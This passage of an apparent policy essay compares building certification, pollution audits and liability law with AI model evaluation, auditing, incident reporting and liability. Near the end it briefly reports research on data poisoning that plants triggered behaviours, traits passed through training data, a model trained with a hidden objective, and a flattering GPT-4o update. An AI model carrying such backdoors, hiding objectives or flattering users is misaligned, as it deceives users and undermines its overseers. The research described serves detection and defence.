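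The certifiers might have caught some of this. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the BBA had not managed the conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products rigorously, and that it too often accepted wording that manufacturers proposed. By the time of the tower's refurbishment, the certificates had become what the inquiry called a "powerful marketing tool". Designers and inspectors were treating them as safety checks, although manufacturers were paying for them to help sell their products.

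Public ownership did not solve the problem. Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building control departments, also issued certificates for products, including K15 and RS5000. The inquiry found that it had failed to take basic steps to make sure the certificates were accurate. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which monitors certifiers, relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed.

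Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product. Kingspan accepts there were serious failings in part of its business but points out that the inquiry did not find they caused the fire. The fault here also differs from the one in New Zealand, where the inquiry described carelessness, ignorance and haste. A checker paid by the manufacturer is badly placed to detect either ignorance or a deliberate plan to withhold results, but a skilled and well-meaning one can correct ignorance more easily.

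The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator take over the testing and certification of products. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but declined to give it that job, arguing that a regulator that both issued and policed certificates would have a new conflict of interest. The objection is reasonable, because an official who has certified a product has a reason not to discover later that it is dangerous. But the decision left certification to commercial bodies.

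### Private certifiers in Australia

From 1993 Australia's states and territories adopted parts of a model law that let owners hire a private building surveyor (the Australian term for a certifier) instead of using the council. In 2017 the ministers responsible for building asked Peter Shergold, a former head of the prime minister's department, and Bronwyn Weir, a lawyer who specialises in regulation, to examine how well governments enforced the national code, which is performance-based like New Zealand's. Grenfell was one reason for the review. In 2014 fire had already climbed 13 storeys of Melbourne's Lacrosse apartment building within minutes through similar cladding.

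*Building Confidence* (Shergold and Weir, 2018) found that private surveyors took part in the vast majority of approvals and that most councils had lost much of their own capacity to check. Shergold and Weir considered a conflict of interest inherent in private certification. Making the owner appoint the surveyor does not remove it, because the builder or designer influences the choice. The insurer FM Global told them of a culture of "not rocking the boat". Apartment buyers had even less protection, since many bought before construction and had no right to oversee it.

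Supervision of the surveyors was weak. Most regulators told Shergold and Weir that they had never proactively audited private surveyors or had started only three or four years earlier, and most of their audits were largely administrative. Authorities in only two of the eight states and territories had ever suspended or cancelled a private surveyor's registration. In the calculation for the certifier with 30 houses, this means the chance of a penalty was very small, so almost any valuable client was worth keeping.

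Some surveyors complained that when they reported a builder who refused to fix a fault, the authorities ignored them or began to investigate the surveyor. Certifiers risk losing a client when they refuse to approve work, so they need prompt support from the state. Without it, they have less reason to refuse the next time.

Shergold and Weir did not recommend abolishing private certification. They pointed out that government checking is also open to poor practice, and that many private surveyors had high integrity. Their proposals aimed to make it easier for surveyors to refuse certification. A client would need a regulator's approval, or have to follow a set procedure, to dismiss a surveyor. Nobody who had helped to design a building could certify it. Surveyors would have a legal duty to report suspected fraud and significant departures from approved plans. They would also send inspection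 results directly to the owner instead of through the builder.

Some states were also considering a "cab-rank" system, in which the government assigns a surveyor to each project, much as a taxi rank sends the next car. Shergold and Weir left that choice to the states. The system would remove the builder's influence over who checks the work, but it would also stop owners from choosing an especially good surveyor. The assigned surveyors would still need supervision.

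The evidence for these findings came mostly from 55 meetings, 14 submissions and earlier government reviews. It shows that people across the industry distrusted the system and that regulators seldom examined it, but not how many bad buildings private surveyors approved or whether councils would have approved fewer. Shergold and Weir found it hard to tell how common the worst behaviour was.

In *Building regulation in Australia*, Ivan Donaldson, a former general manager of the Australian Building Codes Board, writes that ministers accepted the recommendations and drew up a plan to carry them out, mostly state by state, but did not take up the call for a more holistic approach. The board has since published *Integrity of private building*, a set of principles on private surveyors that includes controls on their appointment and dismissal.

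### A field experiment in Gujarat

The building cases cannot show what would have happened if someone else had chosen and paid the same checkers. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, comes much closer to showing this. Certain polluting plants there must hire a private firm each year to carry out an environmental audit, which measures their emissions and is reported to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for randomly chosen plants and compared them with the rest over two years.

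According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 233 entered the new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, these auditors could also earn a bonus for accurate reports.

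Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particles in the air, they reported about 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while repeat measurements found about 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Duflo and colleagues found that plants in the new system also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most.

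Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more accurately on the plants the researchers had assigned them to than on the plants that had hired them. They evidently knew how to measure accurately, so the difference came from their incentives.

The experiment introduced random assignment, a new source for the fee and repeat measurements at the same time, and later added the bonus, so it cannot show precisely how much each contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a smaller effect, because auditors would have no client to please but also little fear of being caught.

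Pollution audits are also easier to reform than AI audits because their results are easier to check. An auditor measures a chimney's emissions with an instrument and compares them with a numerical limit, and a second team can soon repeat the measurement. The result of an AI evaluation depends much more on the testers' skill, so two honest teams may disagree, and a regulator could not tell from the disagreement alone whether one team had cut corners.

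Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas AI has few frontier developers and few organisations able to test their models, so an auditor who offended a developer one year might well be auditing it again the next. Above all, Gujarat's auditors already had the competence they needed. Where nobody yet knows how to find a danger, better incentives will make the report of an inadequate test more honest. That is still an improvement if the report admits that the test is inadequate, which an auditor hired by the developer may prefer not to do.

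### The case for self-certification

New Zealand is moving back toward letting builders check their own work. A scheme that opened on 7 September 2026 allows approved plumbers and drainlayers to certify most of their residential work, and some commercial work, without waiting for a council inspection. The New Zealand Government's *Self-certification scheme unblocks pipeline for plumbers and drainlayers* (2026) reports that more than 60 people were approved in the first week.

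The main argument for self-certification is speed. The government estimates that it will save up to four days and NZ$1,600 per build, or up to NZ$64 million a year across the roughly 40,000 new homes that councils approve annually. The real total will be lower, because that figure assumes every home saves the maximum. The estimate leaves out a further benefit, which is that council inspectors who no longer visit routine pipework could spend the time on unusual walls, which New Zealand checked too little in the 1990s.

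The case for self-certification also rests on sanctions. Applicants must show technical competence, experience, quality controls and arrangements to cover their liability. The Plumbers, Gasfitters and Drainlayers Board, which licenses the trade, can audit their work and discipline them. Suppose a plumber could save $600 by skipping a test, but losing the right to work would cost $600,000 over the rest of a career. Skipping the test would lose money on average if the chance of losing that right were above one in a thousand. A modest number of audits could therefore deter most plumbers who weigh the risk this way.

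This threat works only on people who expect to stay in the trade under their own name. Shergold and Weir mention reports of frequent illegal "phoenix" activity in Australia, in which the owners of a building company escape its debts by letting it fail, then carry on through a new one. A company set up to build a single apartment block has little to lose from a ban on building another.

Plumbing also suits self-certification because its faults tend to show. A plumber can test a drain by filling it with water before it is covered, and occupants will soon notice a blocked or badly leaking pipe. A slow leak inside a wall may take years to appear, but most plumbing work is much easier to test than a wall's resistance to rain. The trade association, Master Plumbers, persuaded the government to widen the scheme. Its members know which jobs are routine, and they also gain from each job the scheme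 covers.

The government plans to extend self-certification to whole houses. Approved companies would certify simple houses and remain subject to government audits, according to the construction consultant Mark Kirby in *New Zealand has a $2.5b building defect problem*. In June 2026, *Building Amendment Bill* (2026), a Cabinet paper from the Office of the Minister for Building and Construction, moved the scheme from the main bill to separate legislation because it needed more time to develop and draft. The main bill, which changes who pays for defects, is going ahead.

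The leaky homes crisis somewhat supports this plan, since companies that built standard houses in volume generally avoided the leaks. A scheme limited to those companies and houses would let the state check less where the record was good. But later governments could widen it, as this government did for plumbers, until it covers designs without that record.

Current inspection results are a reason for caution about self-certification. Kirby reports that Auckland's officials carry out around 160,000 inspections a year and that between 14 and 37 per cent fail the first time, depending on the stage. Those figures cover all builders, and some failures are minor, but an inspector who finds a fault in one visit out of five is evidently catching problems that builders had not corrected.

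Kirby also tried to improve the builders' own checks. In a field trial on Auckland sites, builders followed a guided list of checks on the framing before the inspector came, and the first-time failure rate fell from about 32 to 27 per cent over 193 inspections. In a sample that size, a five-point difference could easily be chance. Even if the improvement was real, more than a quarter of the frames still failed after their builders had checked them against the list. A self-certification scheme for whole houses would have to choose companies that do much better, and keep measuring whether they do.

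### Who tests AI models

The table places the main AI arrangements beside their nearest equivalents in building and pollution control.

| Arrangement | Buildings or pollution | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maker declares compliance | New Zealand plumbers since September 2026 | Developers' own tests and published safety frameworks |
| Maker hires the checker | New Zealand's private certifiers and appraisals, Australian surveyors | Verifiers under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and probably Illinois auditors from 2028 |
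| Authority assigns the checker | Gujarat's reformed audits | Independent experts whom the European Commission may appoint to evaluate a model |
| State checks | England's Building Safety Regulator | Evaluators inside companies under the draft SAFE AI Act |

Most testing of frontier models falls in the first row. Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, resistance to misuse and conduct such as deception, and publish selected results in documents called system cards. One strong argument for self-testing is that a developer's staff already have the inside access that outsiders usually lack.

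Frontier developers face much weaker sanctions than plumbers do. None needs a licence that a regulator could take away. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be liable. Damage to a company's reputation may matter more than the fine, but it happens only if somebody discovers the breach.

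Outside evaluators help, but they work mostly by invitation. METR and the British and American government institutes have tested models before release under agreements with the developers, who decide when and for how long to provide a model and how much internal information to share. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their cooperation. An evaluator who fears losing access has a similar problem to a certifier who fears losing fees.

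The agreements may also cover publication. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, which is a fair reason for a review, but requiring approval gave the company a veto over the report.

Anyone can test a model after release without the developer's permission, as Gray Swan does for its public tracker of how often agents cheat. Such tests resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because a developer that exaggerated its own results would risk being contradicted. But they come too late to stop a release, and they cannot cover models that a company uses only internally. Gray Swan is also not fully independent of the companies it ranks, since Anthropic has used Gray Swan's tests to evaluate its own models. This doesn't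 show that the rankings are biased, but readers of the tracker should know it.

Illinois requires developers to get a yearly audit, so each developer will presumably find, hire and pay its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. The law's supporters can reply that a paid auditor is better than none, and that an accounting firm with many clients can withstand losing one. However, an AI auditor may have only three or four possible clients, so losing one would be harder.

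Illinois could borrow from Gujarat before the audits begin. Developers would pay into a fund, a state office would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model. Developers could legitimately object that an auditor they had not chosen might see trade secrets worth billions of dollars. The state could let a developer reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor, but not pick the replacement.

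Random assignment would not help much if the same two or three firms did all the audits. The state would also need a rule on auditors taking jobs with developers, because developers and audit firms recruit from the same small group of researchers. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it even if the state pays for the audit.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also depends on what the developer's own employees are free to discuss. This became a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI announced the dismissals on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals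 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

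Both accounts may be partly true. A developer has good reasons to control who shares details of unreleased models, because they could help competitors or criminals, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. A company could also enforce a rule more strictly against people whose messages embarrass it. To assess the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, whether METR already had permission to receive it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

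Whatever the answer, other employees now have to guess how frankly they may talk to an evaluator. California's SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to a private evaluator such as METR. New Zealand's inspectors could at least ask a builder what lay behind the plaster without the builder's staff risking their jobs by answering. If Illinois gave its auditors the right to question a developer's employees and protected those who answered, employees and auditors would know in advance which conversations the company could not punish.

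## Defects that appear late, and who pays for them

An employee who speaks frankly to an auditor helps most while a fault is still rare. New Zealand's builders kept building the same kinds of wall for years after the first ones had begun to rot. Detection lag is the time between when a defect is created and when someone who can stop people repeating it recognises it. A long lag increases the number of defects and also affects who pays for them, because in the meantime companies close, legal deadlines pass and houses change owners.

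### Counting the homes at risk

If builders repeat a faulty design at a steady rate, the number of copies when someone recognises the fault equals the yearly output multiplied by the lag in years. According to figures collected by Hunn and colleagues for 1997 to 2001, councils and certifiers approved about 22,500 new dwellings a year, and 40.8 per cent of them, or about 9,180 a year, had monolithic cladding. About 4.4 years passed between the first documented warning, in 1998, and the inquiry's report of August 2002. Over that time builders put up about 40,000 homes with monolithic cladding (9,180 × 4.4).

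This is a count of homes exposed to the problem, not of proven failures. Some homes with monolithic cladding had eaves, good flashings or treated frames, and stayed dry, while some homes with other claddings leaked. The total is close to PwC's 2009 estimate of 42,000 only by coincidence, because PwC was estimating actual failures among homes built over a longer period.

The calculation also leaves out homes built before the warning, although MBIE dates most of the affected buildings from 1994 onwards. Counting from the start of 1994 would double the total to about 80,000, but that is too high because monolithic cladding became popular only gradually. The calculation leaves out homes built after the report as well. The requirement for treated framing returned in April 2004, 19 months after the report, and at the same rate builders would have put up another 14,500 homes with monolithic cladding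 in that time. The real exposure was probably smaller, because councils had become more careful by then.

The number of exposed homes is the building rate multiplied by the time taken to find the fault, so cutting either by the same proportion has the same effect. If officials had limited the new kinds of wall to a tenth of their actual output for the first few years, they would have reduced the number of exposed homes as much as by finding the fault ten times sooner. A limit like this works even if nobody knows what is wrong with the design. However, it also slows down good designs, which is a real drawback when most new designs are good.

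### Why so few people knew

The damage could be hidden inside the walls. Russell Cooney of the Institute of Building Surveyors, who helped advise on the PwC estimate, told the NZ Herald that some houses showed no sign of trouble indoors, but a surveyor who cut a hole could push a hand through the studs. The experts behind the estimate also reported that some South Island buildings from 1995 onwards were only just beginning to show damage in 2009. They suspected that the climate there had merely slowed the decay.

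The lag can be much longer than that. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, describes 61 townhouses in Mount Albert, Auckland. Builders completed them around 2000, and investigators found systemic defects in 2024. The walls had no drainage cavity and relied on coatings and sealant at vulnerable joints. Some timber had decayed so badly that residents had to keep out of parts of the complex. One unit had sold for $850,000, and the next sale was at about $420,000. Mosley applies that difference to all 61 units to estimate a loss of about $26.2 million, but two sales are weak evidence for that figure. The estimated repair cost was lower, at $12.2 million to $18.3 million.

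Owners who knew about a leak feared for the value of their homes, and builders feared having to pay for repairs, so both had reasons to keep quiet. According to Hunn and colleagues, the BIA received only 64 reports of leaking buildings between March and August 2002, though some covered whole developments, including one of 195 units.

Hunn and colleagues reported that most disputes seemed to settle out of court, many under confidentiality agreements, and called this a barrier to gathering "the very information needed for preventative action". A confidential settlement could suit both sides, because the owner got money without a long trial and the builder avoided publicity. But it did not warn people who were about to buy houses with the same window joint.

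This has not changed much. In MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), an analysis of proposed changes to building liability, officials wrote that they could not put a monetary value on the reform, partly because confidential settlements left little data on defect claims. Banning confidentiality might lead defendants to fight more cases, which would hurt owners who need money for repairs. A rule could instead let the parties keep the sum secret but require them to send the regulator a description of the defect, including the products and construction details involved. In the 1990s, such a rule would have let the BIA see whether the same joint was failing in different cities.

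### Three estimates of the bill

Poor information partly explains why the estimates of the cost range from NZ$120 million to NZ$47 billion. They also measure different things.

The lowest estimate, from Hunn and colleagues in 2002, covers only apartments. They estimated that builders put up 1,200 to 2,400 apartments with monolithic cladding each year, assumed that half needed repairs at $20,000 each, and multiplied by ten years to get $120 million to $240 million. Some people told their inquiry that this was excessive, while media reports put the bill at more than $1 billion. The $20,000 assumption looks low compared with other evidence in the inquiry's report, which put repairs in Vancouver at C$35,000 to C$40,000 per apartment.

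PwC's 2009 estimate of NZ$11.3 billion covered dwellings of every kind. Its expert panel estimated the cost at NZ$23 billion, for 89,000 homes, because it expected 80 to 100 per cent of homes with monolithic cladding and untreated frames to fail within 15 years. According to the NZ Herald, government officials applied that failure rate only to homes rated as high-risk under the new scoring system for walls. Louise Cosgriff, a consultant who had worked on an estimate for Auckland, objected that the scoring system assumed treated timber, which many of these homes did not have. If she was right, the officials' method left out many homes that were at risk.

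The journalist Peter Dyer, who wrote *Rottenomics*, explained the NZ$47 billion figure in 1News' *Rottenomics author says leaky buildings saga has cost New Zealand $47 billion* (2019). He multiplied about 174,000 leaky homes, a number from a government-commissioned 2014 report that officials had not released, by PwC's cost of about $270,000 per home. Braddock, a socialist writer who discusses the book, gives the period as 1985 to 2014. The total leaves out other buildings, such as schools and hospitals (RNZ, 2019).

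| Estimate | Homes covered | Number needing repair | Cost per home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunn and colleagues, 2002 | Apartments with monolithic cladding, over ten years | 6,000 to 12,000 | $20,000 | $120 million to $240 million |
| PwC consensus, 2009 | All dwellings, 1992 to 2008 | 42,000 | about $270,000 | $11.3 billion |
| PwC's expert panel, 2009 | All dwellings, 1992 to 2008 | 89,000 | about $260,000 | $23 billion |
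| Dyer, 2019 | All dwellings, 1985 to 2014 | 174,000 | about $270,000 | $47 billion |

The 2014 report used a different method from PwC's, as Dyer acknowledges, so its count may include homes with milder leaks that would cost less to repair. Dyer's period also begins several years before the Building Code came into force, so the total includes homes built under the old detailed rules and cannot be taken as the cost of the 1991 reform. Layton's warning about net costs would also apply to any estimate of that cost. The NZ Herald (2024) nevertheless gives both of Dyer's numbers as minimums. Dyer's estimate is best read as a rough guide to how much New Zealanders may have to spend on leaky homes of every cause, and PwC's is the better guide to the homes of the crisis years.

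### Whether liability could replace inspection

In theory, liability for defects is an attractive way to enforce an outcome-based rule, because it could replace much of the inspection. An inspector has to predict from a drawing whether a wall will suffer "undue dampness", but a court can examine the timber afterwards. If the builder has to pay whenever a wall rots, nobody needs to define the phrase in advance or approve the design. The builder, who knows the work best, would have a reason to find the cheapest way of keeping the wall dry.

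Liability works only if someone finds the damage, traces it to those responsible, sues in time and finds them able to pay. In New Zealand, owners often failed on the last two. The law barred claims more than ten years after the act that caused the damage, so owners could lose the right to sue before they noticed a slow leak. Cosgriff thought that most affected owners were already out of time by 2009. The PwC report estimated that extending the limit to 15 years would save owners $1.2 billion, at the expense of councils, the government and other defendants. John Gray, president of the Home Owners and Buyers Association, told the NZ Herald that a builder had admitted to caring only that a house lasted "10 years and one day". Ten years is short for a frame that is supposed to last 50, though a time limit has a purpose, since witnesses forget, papers disappear and insurers cannot cover a risk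 that never ends.

Builders and developers could also close their companies before a claim arrived. MBIE notes that a company's owners may lawfully wind it up at the end of a project, which limits their exposure to later claims. In litigation over the Gore Street Apartments in Auckland, businesses linked to several of the 15 named defendants kept operating after the defendant companies had entered liquidation.

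Unlike companies, councils could not close, so they could be left to pay other parties' shares of a loss. New Zealand uses joint and several liability, under which an owner can recover the whole loss from any one of the parties who caused it. That party can try to recover the others' shares, but gets nothing from a company that no longer exists. Owners of the Nautilus, a 12-storey Auckland apartment building, sued six defendants, but only Auckland Council and one other were still solvent. The court held the council 20 per cent responsible, which would have been $4.8 million of the $24 million total. MBIE reports that the council ended up paying about 95 per cent, or nearly $23 million.

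In *Liability outcomes in the building sector*, a consultants' report for MBIE, Davies and Tran (2018) tried to add up such cases for 2008 to 2018 from the limited data available. According to the NZ Herald, they estimated about 8,800 disputes and $3.8 billion in damages for residential property. Councils and the other bodies that approve building work paid about $1 billion, roughly a third of it to cover the shares of builders and developers that had failed. Homeowners were still about $458 million short. These figures leave out owners who never made a claim.

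The regulator, the Building Industry Authority (BIA), paid nothing. Owners of the 153-unit Sacramento complex in Auckland alleged that it had been negligent in its handling of cladding fixed directly over untreated timber, in its reviews of private certifiers, and in failing to make sure that one certifier had enough insurance. The High Court allowed all three claims to go to trial, Building Today reported. On 1 December 2005 five Court of Appeal judges unanimously struck them out, according to Mondaq's *NZ Local Government Bulletin* (2005), which said the decision left little prospect of recovering money from the Crown in nearly 4,000 other claims.

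The judges' main reason was the BIA's distance from the work that caused the loss. NZ Herald's *Leaky home owners 'out on limb'* reports their view that the BIA set rules and gave advice but did not check individual buildings, and that courts are less likely to hold a public body responsible the further it is from such work. Councils then tried to make the BIA's successor pay part of their bills. The Supreme Court of New Zealand struck out one such claim in June 2012, in *North Shore City Council v The Attorney-General*. Building Today reports that a later attempt by a council also failed.

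There is a good argument for protecting regulators. If taxpayers had to cover the losses from every national rule that turned out badly, officials would have a strong reason never to approve anything new. But the BIA alone could change the rules for the whole country, so it could have shortened the lag more than anyone else, and under the courts' decisions it paid no damages for its delay. Parliament did in a sense penalize it by abolishing it in 2004.

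Liability did change how the councils acted. Cosgriff said that from 2003 the big councils refused to sign off many houses that might leak, to avoid liability. By then builders had been putting up such houses for about nine years. A damages claim depends on someone finding the rot, so the threat of one has little effect on a builder or council that does not yet know the design is bad.

### The Building Amendment Bill

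The New Zealand government's Building Amendment Bill would change who pays for defects. It had its first reading on 2 July 2026, and the public could comment until 15 November, according to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system* (2026). The bill is not yet law, and a parliamentary committee is due to report on it by 29 December. If Parliament passes it, the liability changes will start a year later and apply only to work approved after they start.

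The Bill replaces joint and several liability with proportionate liability, under which each party pays only for its own share of the fault. If a party has disappeared, the owner bears its share. If this rule had applied to the Nautilus, the council would have paid $4.8 million. If the other solvent defendant had still paid about $1.2 million, the owners would have had to cover the remaining $18 million.

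Two safeguards are meant to fill such gaps. Designers, including architects and engineers, would need insurance against claims for negligent work. Builders would have to provide a home warranty for most residential work worth $100,000 or more. According to the Office of the Minister for Building and Construction, the warranty would have to cover defective work for at least one year and structural defects for at least ten. These terms are weak for leaky homes. The warranty would cover a leak found in the sixth year only if the damage counted as structural, and by the time the damage was that serious, the frame might have been rotting for years.

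Hesketh Henry's *Proportionate liability* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Bill, identifies further gaps. Apartment buildings over 10 metres high and mixed developments with shops would not need warranties. The new liability rules would generally not cover people who make or supply building materials. The Bill requires a warranty to provide an "adequate level of cover" but does not define "adequate". The government could also suspend the insurance and warranty requirements for up to two years at a time if cover became unavailable or unaffordable.

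Ministers argue that the present rule is unfair and makes councils too cautious. In the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026), the minister for building called it a "handbrake" on the system. MBIE says it also lets bad builders shift their costs onto ratepayers and gives owners a reason to sue the council instead of whoever did the damage. Nearly everyone MBIE consulted supported the change to proportionate liability if it came with warranties. Australian officials in three jurisdictions also favoured proportionate liability, combined with compulsory insurance, licensing and a good system for resolving disputes.

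New Zealand's Law Commission reviewed joint and several liability in 1998 and 2014. Both times it recommended keeping the rule, because it thought owners who had done nothing wrong should not go uncompensated. In 2014 it accepted that councils had become insurers of last resort, and suggested capping their liability and looking into a national guarantee scheme for homes.

MBIE also expects owners to choose their builders more carefully once they bear more of the risk. Owners could plausibly avoid a builder with a record of unfinished jobs, but they can't judge the quality of work hidden inside a wall, and someone buying a ten-year-old house does not choose the builder at all. The officials who reviewed the analysis rated it as only partially meeting their standard, citing the limited evidence for this change in behaviour. AUT's *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem* warns that the change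 would probably coincide with wider self-certification, so owners could lose an outside check on the work at about the same time as they lose the council's ability to cover what other parties fail to pay.

Warranties could make up for some of this by giving the checker a stake in the result, which New Zealand's private certifiers lacked. A company that has to pay for defects has a reason to inspect the work and refuse bad builders. *Mandatory home warranties*, from interest.co.nz, quotes an MBIE manager who sees signs of more competition among providers, with interest from Australia.

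Homes built to a popular design can share its defects, so their warranty claims are not independent. Consider a provider covering 10,000 homes, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $270,000 claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 100, worth $27 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. But if 4,000 of the homes share a design that turns out to rot, claims on those homes would total about $1.1 billion. Hunn and colleagues noted in 2002 that Vancouver's builders' home warranty scheme had collapsed after homes there leaked. The power to suspend New Zealand's warranties would be most tempting to use in such a crisis, when owners needed them most. Suspension would protect builders of new houses from having to stop work, but it would leave their buyers uncovered.

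### AI failures that show, and those that wait

Users find some AI failures much faster than New Zealanders found rotten frames. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and endorse poor ideas. Users posted examples within days, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Having many users makes such failures easier to spot. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model and one in a million goes visibly wrong, there are 100 failures a day. Even if only one affected user in a hundred complains, the developer gets about one complaint a day.

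This helps only when the failure occurs in ordinary use and the user can recognise it. A user can easily check whether a legal citation is false, but may not notice that a medical recommendation is slightly worse than it should be. Three kinds of defect could stay hidden even from hundreds of millions of users.

The first is a dangerous capability that nobody has yet drawn out. In 2022 researchers found that telling an existing model to think step by step raised its accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18 to 79 per cent. The model already had this ability, but earlier testers would have underestimated it. Better instructions or tools might bring out an ability to help with weapons in the same way, after the developer has finished its tests.

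A model can also acquire an unwanted trait in training. In 2025 researchers, some of them at Anthropic, reported that one model could pass on a preference to another through training data that seemed unrelated to it, provided both came from the same base model. People screening the data would see nothing wrong. Since developers often train new models on the output of older ones, such a trait might spread from one generation to the next, much as a faulty detail in a standard house design is repeated in each house built from it.

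Finally, somebody may plant a behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small and roughly constant number of documents planted in the training data could produce such a behaviour in models of different sizes. The behaviour in their study was harmless. Ordinary users are unlikely to produce such a trigger, so a billion conversations may provide no more evidence of this kind of defect than a thousand.

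Researchers created the defects in these studies deliberately, which shows that such defects can exist but not how common they are in released models. Testers can find such defects. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one group trained a hidden objective into a model, and three of four other teams discovered it. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internals or training data.

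### Incident reports, patches and withdrawals

New incident-reporting laws could shorten the lag for failures that someone notices. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a hidden defect may go unreported for years. The reports can still help connect cases, because a developer that sees one strange event may dismiss it, but an office that receives similar reports from three companies has reason to look for a common cause. New Zealand's councils each saw a few rotten walls, and until 2002 nobody had the job of comparing their cases.

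How the office handles the reports matters as much. California's law exempts individual reports from public-records requests and provides for an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. Secrecy protects details that criminals could use, and companies may report more candidly if competitors cannot read their reports. But if other developers get only totals, they cannot check their own models for the same fault. American aviation has a useful compromise. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and other staff, removed the names, and published what happened and how.

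Once a developer finds a defect, it can usually act much faster than a builder. A house with no drainage cavity needs new cladding, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for all users within hours. This shortens the delay between recognising a defect and correcting it, which added many months in New Zealand, but not the time it takes to recognise the defect.

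A fix can also hide a defect instead of removing it. If developers train a model to refuse the particular requests that caused trouble, the underlying ability may remain and reappear when someone words the request differently. As with painting over a damp wall, only further tests can show whether the problem is gone. Some harm also outlasts the model. If a model has written insecure code for thousands of companies, the code stays in their products after the developer withdraws the model, and somebody has to find and fix each copy.

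Withdrawing an AI model also has commercial costs. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days. OpenAI had not withdrawn the model for safety reasons, but a developer that did so might face similar pressure. Businesses that have built products on a particular version can also lose money when it disappears. A regulator that wants fast withdrawals should require developers to plan them in advance, including a substitute for customers to use in the meantime.

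None of this works for a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are openly available. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An announcement of a fault will reach careful users, but people who want the dangerous behaviour will ignore it.

Open weights also have a safety advantage, because researchers anywhere can examine the model's internals without the developer's permission, which should help them find some hidden defects sooner. But nobody can remove those defects from the copies already in use. Earlier detection is worth that drawback for minor faults, though not for a serious ability to help with weapons.

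A developer can reduce the risk by testing for the worst case before release. Before publishing two open models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one for biological and hacking tasks, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. Developers could also offer a model on their own computers for some months before publishing the weights, which would expose the visible failures while a recall was still possible. Hidden failures might well go unnoticed, as they would in any trial based on ordinary use.

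### Liability and insurance for AI harm

People harmed by an AI system in the United States mostly have to rely on state negligence and product liability law, which judges are still working out how to apply to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims over her son's suicide against Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for some of the claims. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. Settling may have got the families money sooner, but no court decided whether the app's design was defective, and other developers did not learn what would have made the app safe.

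California's frontier law offers victims little help, because only the Attorney General can enforce it and the penalties go to the state. Another California law, in force since January 2026, helps more by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove that the defendant was at fault or the product was defective, and that the fault or defect caused the harm.

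The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals more directly with late defects. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that their own updates introduce, and victims do not have to prove negligence. Claims normally expire after ten years, or after 25 if an injury was slow to appear. Similar rules would have helped New Zealand's owners, though the Directive does not cover purely financial losses. Where several companies are liable, it keeps the joint and several rule that New Zealand plans to drop.

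The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion protects volunteers, who could not bear the risk, but it may leave a victim with nobody to sue when a stranger modifies an open model. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

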